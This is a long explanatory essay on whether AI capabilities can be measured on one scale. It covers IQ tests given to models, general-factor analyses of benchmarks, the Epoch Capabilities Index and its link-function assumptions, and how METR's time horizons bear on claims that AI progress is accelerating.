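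In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to have their programs take real IQ tests instead of playing chess or quiz games. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that Sanghi's program had already made a start, and that its success showed a problem with the idea. Psychologists have refined IQ tests for over a century to work well on people, and the tests assume abilities that nearly everyone has. Test makers could pick only the items that current machines fail, but these would separate people from machines without necessarily measuring intelligence, and would need replacing as machines improved.

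Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also argue that there is no natural norm sample of machines. Someone can write a program that solves the hard items and fails the easy ones, and the "average machine" depends entirely on which machines one counts. Sühr and colleagues raise the same problem for language models. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo instead favour defining difficulty mathematically, so that it does not depend on who takes the test. Hernández-Orallo had already helped to build a test of this kind, in which the difficulty of a series is roughly the length of the shortest program that generates it. People's scores on it correlated strongly with their IQs, but Sanghi's program then did slightly better than people. A researcher can know exactly how hard an item is and still not know whether a machine solved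 it through a general ability or a specialised trick.

Sanghi's program could complete series and little else, whereas today's models that score highly on pattern puzzles also do well on benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. It is much less plausible that these models owe their results to a short list of rules. The evidence for this comes from the benchmarks rather than the IQ scores, since Sanghi's program shows that a machine can get an average IQ without such a range of abilities.

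### Rising scores in people

Studies of the Flynn effect, the long rise in raw scores on IQ tests, have found that measurement invariance can fail even between generations in the same country. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, note that the gains were about twice as large on tests of reasoning with new problems as on tests of acquired knowledge. If scores rise three points per decade, the average person at the start of an eighty-year period would score 76 on the norms from the end of it. Few people believe that most of their great-grandparents were close to intellectually disabled, so the scores may not mean the same thing in both generations.

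Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined five intelligence tests, including the Dutch Wechsler scale between 1967 and 1999. They found that measurement invariance did not hold, because on some subtests people from different generations with the same underlying ability had different expected scores. A rise in the abilities that the tests were designed to measure therefore could not fully explain the rise in scores.

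The same check can explain a fall in scores. French adults appeared to do worse on the Wechsler scale in 2009 than in 1999, but a later analysis found that some items had worked differently in the two groups. By contrast, Andrzejewski and colleagues confirmed invariance for an Austrian test between 2011 and 2018, when scores were still rising. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that it also held for German students, whose scores on a reasoning test fell by about five IQ points per decade. The German decline is therefore better evidence of a change in ability than the French one.

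Mach, scores on the Mensa Norway test have risen by roughly 20 points a year, much faster than the rise of three points a decade in people's IQ scores. Psychologists can't assume that the rise among people reflects an equal rise in the ability that the puzzles measure in them, so nobody can assume this for machines either.

The statistical check is harder to apply to models than to generations of people because models have no natural population. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* suggests a partial solution, which is to analyse the mental steps anyone would have to complete to solve an item. This analysis makes sense even for a single test-taker. The comparison of people and models on digit span is a simple example.

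### Test items in the training data

If the answers to a test are in a model's training data, the model may reproduce them without working anything out. In the equation above, this raises the intercepts for those items, because the model has a better chance of answering them correctly than a person with the same reasoning ability. On the Mensa Norway test, remembering five answers that it would otherwise have got wrong would add 15 points to a model's IQ score.

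An offline test such as TrackingAI's prevents this as long as its items stay out of the training data. Researchers can get some of the same protection for written questions by rewording them, as Jung and colleagues did with their questionnaires.

A model that takes an offline test may still have practised on puzzles of the same type. Sanghi's program had not seen the tests it passed, but the people who wrote it had studied many IQ tests and knew which kinds of question to expect. Similarly, a language model may have learned from thousands of published matrix puzzles that the missing piece often continues a rotation or completes a set of shapes. Applying such a rule to a new puzzle takes more than memory, and people who practise do the same. But human norms come mostly from people with little practice, so comparing a model with them may still be unfair.

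Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can compare models more fairly by first giving each one the same further training on the type of task in the test, which evens out differences in preparation. Human norms would remain a problem, since nobody can give the norm sample the same training.

### Ranking models without comparing them to people

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of these criticisms, because a test that is useless for comparing a model with a person may still show which of two models is better. Sühr and colleagues associate this view with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and largely agree with it. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers rebuilt the test sets of two popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with new pictures. The models' accuracy scores changed considerably, but their ranking stayed much the same.

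On this view, TrackingAI's table can be informative even if its IQ numbers are not. The best models now solve more puzzles in both the public and the offline set than earlier ones did, which is reasonable evidence that models have got better at such puzzles.

Rankings also have weaknesses. Sühr and colleagues note that the order of models is stable only when their developers trained them on the same data, but AI companies use different data. Rankings depend on the mix of questions, too. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in a plain average. A company could move its model up the ranking by training it on law, but it would be odd to call that an increase in general intelligence.

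## Whether AI ability fits on a single line

People often call one AI model smarter than another without saying at what. This makes sense only if a model that does better at one kind of task usually does better at others too. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) calls the underlying assumption the linear model, which holds that every intelligent being has at least a rough place on a single scale of intelligence. Many forecasts depend on this assumption. For instance, a chart that shows AI intelligence growing exponentially needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

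Critics objected in 2023 that AI has no equivalent of the general factor, *g*. If it had one, they argued, researchers could test a model on a few tasks and predict how it would do on others. Instead, new models kept surprising their developers. AI had also acquired its skills in what seemed like the wrong order. Computers beat the best human chess players long before they could write a passable letter, and models that wrote good essays still miscounted the letter "i" in "inconspicuous".

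Researchers have since checked whether AI skills correlate. Among language models they do, and more strongly than in people.

### One factor among hundreds of models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took their data from a public leaderboard in March 2024. They kept 591 of its 3,862 models because many were near copies of each other. They put together 12 tests from existing benchmarks, including word problems in arithmetic, questions on law and history, and everyday scenes to complete. All the tests correlated positively with each other, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

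They then estimated each test's loading on a general factor, λ. Averaging the squared loadings over the 12 tests gives the share of the variation that the factor accounts for:

(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₁₂²) / 12 = 7.87 / 12 = 66%

The human studies that Ilić and Gignac cite put the figure for people at 40 to 50%.

Part of the difference comes from better measurement. Random error weakens correlations, and model scores contain little of it because models don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions per test. Among the six shortest tests, where random error matters more, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full IQ test, since they didn't cover spatial puzzles, memory or speed. But even the verbal parts of the Wechsler scale, which resemble each other, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

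In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found an even stronger factor in the results of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. It accounted for 75% of the variation overall and more than half on each benchmark.

The main result against a single line is older. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and needed three factors, named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. That is a small sample for so many tasks. The factors also overlapped. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so the study did not find unrelated skills.

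### Newer models are better at everything

A strong factor can appear simply because newer models are better than older ones at most tasks, which makes scores on different benchmarks correlate. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of all ages because both increase as children grow up.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove this effect. The data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five main benchmarks: general exam questions, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Krakauer used principal components, a close relative of factor analysis, to find the weighted average of scores that captures the most variation. That average captured 90% of the variation.

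Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The share fell to 77%, but all ten correlations stayed positive. A model that scored above the line in mathematics therefore usually scored above it in programming too. Time probably also accounts for some of the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found.

Another way to reduce the effect is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science:

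| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share captured by one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last two columns are closely related. If all pairs of K benchmarks have the same correlation r, the share is

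(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

which for four benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73 gives 80%. The formula also shows why shares from different studies are hard to compare. A correlation of 0.45 between every pair of tests gives 50% with twelve tests but 56% with five.

Krakauer attributes the fall to companies beginning to specialise after early 2024. Until then, they had all trained ever larger models on more data. Some then built models that reason at length before answering, for example, and others tuned theirs for programming. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The last row has only four models, too few for any statistical test, and Krakauer treats it as purely descriptive. The drop from 92% to 80% rests on fifteen models and may have a simpler cause, since average scores rose a good deal between those two periods. Once most models get nearly everything right, the remaining differences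 depend on a handful of questions, and correlations fall even if the models are no more specialised.

Krakauer also subtracts the general component and finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. With five benchmarks, the subtraction alone produces an average of about −1/4, because a model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero and a high score on one benchmark has to be offset by lower scores on others. The negative average is therefore little evidence for Krakauer's interpretation that models gain one skill by losing another. However, competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests that there are narrower abilities beneath the general one, as there are in people.

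### Is it just size?

Larger models also tend to be better at most things. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the numbers inside a model that are set during training. Most of the gain came below about 10 billion parameters.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Across 19 tasks, such as working out dates, tracking shuffled objects and recommending films, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, falling to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as that between mental tests in people.

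An ordinary factor analysis of these tasks produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that all the factors explained together. Kearns then built a model that lets size influence the abilities directly and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score instead of a straight line. This model produced two large factors instead of one dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36%.

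Kearns credits the treatment of size for this split, but a version in the thesis with the S-shaped curve and without size produced almost the same one, 41% and 37%. The curve, which changes the spacing of the scores, seems to be the main cause. Two large factors also don't rule out a general ability, since Kearns's method allows factors to correlate.

Even if size explained the whole factor, general ability in models could still be real, because size could be its cause. Psychologists have proposed brain size as a cause of *g* in people without concluding that *g* doesn't exist. The factor would be less useful, though, since anyone could work out a model's ability from its size. In Kearns's data, size accounts for a little under half of the variation in the dominant factor, so the factor carries information that size doesn't.

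### Which models and which tests

The lack of a natural population of models is a problem for factor analysis too. Kearns notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their skills correlate even if no common mechanism produces those skills.

The choice of benchmarks also affects which factors appear. A test that every model passes or every model fails doesn't distinguish between them, so it can't contribute to a factor. Designers therefore aim for tasks that current models partly fail, and companies then work to improve their scores on those tasks. Krakauer points out that psychological testing has no such feedback loop. Haznitrama and colleagues attribute their single factor partly to a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

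They therefore gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people: matrices in the style of Raven's, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, but their scores on the picture form of the matrices correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result casts some doubt on using such puzzles to give a model an IQ, even though reasoning tests of this kind are among the best single indicators of *g* in people.

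The general factor in models is therefore probably different from the human one. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the best indicator of the factor was a set of questions on algebra and statistics. They called the factor "artificial general ability" because they were unsure whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, which is how much a model has learned from its training. Finding a general factor in each group also doesn't put people and models on the same scale, which would require measurement invariance.

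### Uneven abilities

Correlations leave out something that the critics of 2023 cared about. Suppose that three models get these results:

| Model | Exam questions | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 40% |

The two columns have a correlation of exactly 1, so a single factor accounts for all the differences between the models. Yet all three are much worse at counting than at exams, while nearly any adult who can pass the exams can count. A correlation depends only on how the models differ from one another, so a weakness they all share doesn't affect it. The critics were wrong about correlations, but they can still be right about the odd order of AI skills.

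The tests by Haznitrama and colleagues show such a difference. People solved about 81% of the matrices as pictures but only about 44% when letters and symbols replaced the shapes, whereas the models generally did better with text. In the search for tokens, people mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, and they scored 0.98 out of 1 when they had a written record of their moves. The models always had this record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 improved from 0.63 to 0.99 when it got a description in words along with the picture. Most tests had only 9 to 11 human participants, but the differences are large.

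The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) that tested 18 models on 544 simple questions most people can answer. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

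The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98% of the time. The exam's stricter measure counts a family as solved only if a model gets every variant right on every run. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. The weakest model solved fewer than one family in five, although it could solve nearly all of them with several tries.

Models' mistakes must be concentrated in certain families of questions. If they were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers in a family (four variants, four runs each) right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61), and the actual figure is much higher. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less on visual problems than on text.

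These figures don't measure how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had shared on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted the failures to look absurd. The exam does show that some gaps persist in models from a generation that, the paper notes, achieved gold-medal results in a world programming final.

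Individual examples of such gaps tend to become outdated quickly. *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, a forum post, argues that no human could grow up able to write Python and dozens of languages yet unable to count the words in their own text. Its main example was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced 401 words when asked for 269. A commenter tried the task on OpenAI's o3 and reported that it succeeded. The post also withdrew a claim that Gemini could not finish a Pokémon game. An argument for uneven abilities that relies on a single mistake may therefore need a new example every few months.

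### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think we should expect such gaps. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so for many goals in many environments. People, bats and chess programs all do well in some environments and fail in others. They call human intelligence "familiar" because it resembles our own, and AI "strange" because its design and history differ from ours. AI will therefore combine skills beyond any person's with errors few people would make.

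Their main argument against a single scale is that turning many abilities into one number requires someone to list the types of task and decide how much each one counts. There are many reasonable ways to do this, they give different results, and nothing about the models themselves determines which weights are right. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in vision, while another scores 60 in both. With equal weights, the first model leads by 65 to 60. If vision counts for three quarters of the total, the second leads by 60 to 52.5.

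This argument is strongest when each model is better at different things. But a third model with 95 in mathematics and 70 in vision beats both of the others whatever the weights, as long as none is negative. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. Among language models, abilities correlate strongly, so one model often beats another at nearly everything. The weights matter much more in comparisons between models and people, whose strengths differ more. They would matter less if AI came to outperform people at almost every task. A commenter on the forum post about intelligence scales expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, and thought a single line good enough to show that change.

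Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that one bizarre failure doesn't show that an AI system lacks general ability. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions without anyone doubting their general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a system has the range of abilities that the score would suggest in a person.

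Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop measuring intelligence altogether. They note that the ranking of models on the ARC-AGI puzzles differs from the ranking by users' preferences, and propose to measure generality instead, starting with the expected performance over a range of tasks:

E(M) = Σₜ q(t) f(M, t)

Here f(M, t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and q(t) is the weight given to that task. They also measure how a model's successes are spread over easy and hard tasks, because a model that fails only the hardest tasks is more predictable than one with the same average that also fails trivial ones. This would capture the kind of failure that Humanity's First Exam tests for. The argument about weights still applies, however, because somebody has to choose q(t).

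### Strength, football and intelligence

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Scott Alexander (2023) gives the best-known defence of a general notion of intelligence in AI. He accepts that the notion is fuzzy and compares it to physical strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother is shorthand for many separate facts about lifting, wrestling and grip. The shorthand works because these abilities usually go together. It fails when the comparison is between Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one may be better at boxing and the other at lifting weights.

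Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but it makes little sense to ask whether he was smarter than Beethoven. Scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, close to the 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. Anyone who finds "strength" a useful word should therefore accept "intelligence" too.

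Alexander also explains why the notion should apply to AI. For decades, researchers tried to build expert knowledge of language or vision into their programs, but simpler systems with more computing power and data kept outperforming these programs. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this the Bitter Lesson. If the same network can learn almost anything, making it larger or giving it more data should improve many skills at once. GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 at both mathematics and language, although OpenAI had not designed a separate part for each.

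A reply to the essay describes a hypothetical "football quotient" that sums up dribbling, shooting and other skills. It would be useful for comparing players, but GPT-4 would do very well on a written test about football and be unable to take the practical one, while a trained monkey might do well on the practical test and fail the written one. According to the reply, people share nearly the same basic equipment, including sight, long-term memory and control of their limbs, so tests mostly measure how well that equipment works. AI systems may lack whole parts of it. One agent that played the video game Minecraft could mine diamonds but could not build a house because its vision was too poor.

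The factor analyses published since then support Alexander on language models, though nearly all their tests used text. Even according to the reply, a single notion of intelligence is useful for comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4. The reply remains convincing for machines of different kinds. Its example is GPT-3 and a self-driving car. Neither can attempt the other's tasks, so there are no shared results for calculating a correlation or placing both on one line.

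## Whether equal gaps in score mean equal gaps in ability

Researchers can put most language models in a rough order, because a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others. But an order doesn't show how far apart the models are, which matters for questions people often ask, such as whether a new model is a big leap or whether progress is speeding up.

Part of Anthropic's safety policy depends on the answer. The policy, adopted in July 2026, sets a threshold that the company crosses when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's own contribution is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, examined the company's progress for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic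 in October 2026* (2026). It found a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on AECI, an Anthropic benchmark index (EconoTimes, 2026, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*). METR's broader estimate was that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

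### Speed depends on spacing

Suppose a company releases one model a year, and three successive models score 100, 110 and 120 on one scale. The gain is 10 points each year, so progress looks steady. On a second scale, the models rank in the same order but score 1, 4 and 16. The gain is then 3 points in the first year and 12 in the second, so progress looks four times as fast in the second year.

Changing only the zero or the unit does no such damage. For models released at equal intervals, the speed-up is

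(C₃ − C₂) / (C₂ − C₁)

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are their scores. If every score C becomes aC + b, the b's cancel in the subtractions and the a's cancel in the division. A claim such as "twice as fast" therefore makes sense on any interval scale, but not on a scale that gives only the order.

Test makers create the even steps of the IQ scale by fitting scores to a bell curve. If they reported the same results as percentiles, the gap between 85 and 100 would be 34 points and the gap between 130 and 145 would be about 2.

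The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has made this objection to his whole field since the 1990s. He argues that whether a trait like intelligence is a quantity is an empirical question, and that psychologists have mostly assumed the answer. A physicist can show that length is a quantity by laying two one-metre rods end to end and finding that they match a two-metre rod. Psychologists have no comparable way to combine two people with an IQ of 80 into one with an IQ of 160. Indirect tests look for patterns in the order of results that should appear if the trait is a quantity, but Michell complains that psychologists seldom run them. He partly blames Stevens, who counted any assignment of numbers according to a rule as measurement.

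Michell's challenge implies that even spacing on a scale is no evidence of even spacing in the trait if the spacing came from an assumption. IQ could still be useful, and intelligence could still be a quantity. The bell curve assumption in IQ is easy to notice. The corresponding assumption in the main index of AI capability is harder to notice because it is inside a formula.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

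Models now improve so fast that they soon go from failing nearly all of a benchmark to passing nearly all of it, so each benchmark is useful only briefly. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combined about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and placed about 200 models on it, although most had results on only some of the benchmarks.

The ECI uses item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. These models estimate test-takers' abilities and the questions' difficulty together, so they can compare students who sat different exams. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as a single question.

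The simplest rule would be that a model's score rises in proportion to the gap between its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D. Such a rule soon predicts scores above 100% or below zero. Epoch therefore passes the gap through a link function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It chose the logistic curve, the usual choice in the field:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

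α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly the score rises once capability gets close to difficulty. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should get 59% and 72%.

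The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown in advance, so a computer searches for the values that together best reproduce all the scores. This is less circular than it sounds because the results overlap. If models that do well everywhere else do badly on one benchmark, that benchmark must be hard, and a model that does well on it must be capable. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't force newer models to rank higher. It does assume that one number is enough to describe a model, which Epoch calls an over-simplification.

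The scores don't determine where the scale starts or how big a point is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so every expected score stays the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Epoch sets the starting point and the size of a point by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5 had 2.7 points, and the best models were gaining about 0.6 a year.

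The two fixed models set the ECI's scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water set a thermometer's. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer can agree at both points and still disagree in between, because the two liquids expand slightly differently. Similarly, fixing two models' scores on the ECI doesn't determine the spacing of the models between or beyond them.

### How the link function sets the spacing

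Turning the equation round gives the gap that corresponds to a score p:

C − D = (1/α) ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so equal gaps in capability multiply the odds by the same factor. If three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, their odds are about 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Each is about 2.7 times the one before, so the formula puts the models about one unit apart, even though the first gap in score is 23 percentage points and the second is only 15.

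Other S-shaped curves would give a different answer. The table uses two that are also well known in statistics. In it, x stands for α(C − D), and the first step in each row is set to 1.

| Link function | Step from 50% to 73% | Step from 73% to 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic: 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) | 1 | 1 |
| Complementary log-log: 1 − exp(−exp(x)) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Log-log: exp(−exp(−x)) | 1 | 1.14 |

With the same three scores, progress was steady, slowed down or sped up, depending on the curve.

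Results from several benchmarks can help show which curve is right, though results from just one can't. Epoch assumes that every benchmark has the same curve, only shifted sideways or stretched. Two models' scores on an easy benchmark must then imply the same gap in ability as their scores on a hard one, and a badly chosen curve would produce contradictions. This works only if the benchmarks share a curve, and there is little reason to expect that they do. One benchmark may consist of questions of similar difficulty, while another has a long tail of nearly impossible ones, so that scores rise slowly near the top.

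Without the shared curve, the spacing disappears altogether. Suppose each benchmark may have any curve f, provided it always rises. Now take any other rising function g, replace each capability C by g(C), and replace each benchmark's curve by one that first undoes g. The expected score is

f(g⁻¹(g(C))) = f(C)

which is what it was before. Three models at 130, 140 and 150 could just as well be at 130, 131 and 150, with curves that climb very steeply between 130 and 131. A weaker form of item response theory called Mokken scaling works with such free curves, and it yields only an order.

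Swapping the logistic curve for another common one changes the gaps between neighbouring models on the index but leaves the broad picture much the same. Even replacing every model's ECI with its rank gives a similar chart, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97. This is only mildly reassuring, because rank is a poor measure of how fast models are improving. A company could make progress in the ranking look ten times as fast by releasing one improvement in ten instalments.

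The greater worry is that benchmarks change along with the models, because researchers design new ones to separate the best models of the day. If models improved more and more slowly while each new benchmark picked up finer differences than the last, scores could rise much as they would under steady progress. We can distinguish slowing progress from steady progress in the fit only by assuming a shared curve. That assumption is the most doubtful one in the fit, and it matters most when someone uses the index to look for acceleration, including the apparent change of trend in 2024.

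### The comparison with chess ratings

Epoch likens a model's capability to the Elo rating of a chess player. The likeness is close, because the chance that player A beats player B, leaving draws aside, is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are their ratings. This is the logistic curve again, with 10 in place of e. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 200 means a 76% chance of winning.

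Elo has no slopes, so its points have a concrete meaning that ECI points lack. A gain of 100 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8 against every opponent. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 on WeirdML but by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. An item response model with equal slopes, called a Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, would share Elo's advantage. If someone could assemble enough benchmarks with equal slopes, each one-point gain on the resulting index would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark.

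Such a scale would be a real interval scale, but it would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. In chess, the odds of winning are nearly the same thing as being good at the game, but in most other fields odds and ability don't match so closely. A pupil who gets 80% on a mathematics test has odds of four to one, and one who gets 50% has odds of one to one, yet few teachers would call the first pupil four times as good at mathematics.

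### Time horizons

Minutes, unlike ECI points, have a true zero, and anyone can understand them. METR uses them to express what a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results:

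chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve for that model, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it has a 50% chance. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of one hour has a 27% chance on a two-hour task and a 73% chance on a half-hour one. The horizon is not the length of time for which a model can work by itself. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do.

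The equation has the same form as Epoch's. The logarithm of the time a person needs has replaced difficulty, and the logarithm of the horizon has replaced capability. When the ECI appeared, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, as Epoch AI notes. That gives the following conversion:

| ECI | Time horizon, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|
| 130 | 1 |
| 135 | 2 |
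| 140 | 4 |
| 145 | 8 |
| 150 | 16 |

If models gain ECI points at a steady rate, the left-hand column plots as a straight line over time, while the right-hand column plots as an exponential curve, which looks like an explosion. Both plots show nearly the same data on different vertical axes. The share of METR's tasks that a model solves also rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of its horizon, by about six percentage points per doubling.

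Whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. METR (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every six to seven months over the long run. Measured in minutes, the speed of progress doubles just as often, while on a logarithmic scale it is constant. If Anthropic's policy used minutes, this trend alone would repeatedly make progress count as "twice as fast", even if the company did not change how it does research.

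One argument for the logarithmic axis is that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. An experienced programmer may take ten minutes to fix a fault that takes a beginner a whole day, but hardly anyone would say the programmer is fifty times as able. Psychologists also find that the times people take on test questions differ by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. AI may therefore be improving steadily, with the curve exponential only because of how long people need for hard tasks. METR's times also depend on whom it hires. The top engineers at AI companies would be faster than the people it timed, so timing them instead would make every task, and every horizon, shorter.

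Even equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that only had to keep rising, and the curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit somewhat better. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for models than a 2-minute one. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

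Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, on an odds scale like a Rasch model's, and then stretched the results to fit METR's chart. The two sets of points matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability measured in odds, with labels in minutes that are somewhat wrong in the flat region. The tasks in the set take up to 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that nobody knows whether longer tasks would continue the straight part of the curve or begin another flat part.

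### One version against all earlier progress

News reports often treat the time horizon as if it measured ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, has one of 719. If minutes measured ability, this one update, which added 426 minutes, would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which added up to 293.

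METR has revised both figures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes on an enlarged set of tasks, up from 289 on the old set. The news site Aigazine reported that METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours. METR then corrected a mistake in its calculations on 3 March 2026.

| METR's estimates | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 320 minutes | about 870 minutes | about 550 minutes |
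| After the correction | 293 minutes | 719 minutes | 426 minutes |

The odd conclusion still holds after the correction. It would follow for any model that more than doubled the previous record, and a trend of regular doublings is bound to produce such models. Counting doublings gives a more believable picture. There were about 6.2 doublings from GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, to Opus 4.5, and 1.3 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

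Someone who defends minutes as a measure of ability could answer that the example relies on an unusually strong model and a 50% success rate. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was only about 40% as large as all the progress before it. Even that much progress is hard to believe of an update that took less than three months.

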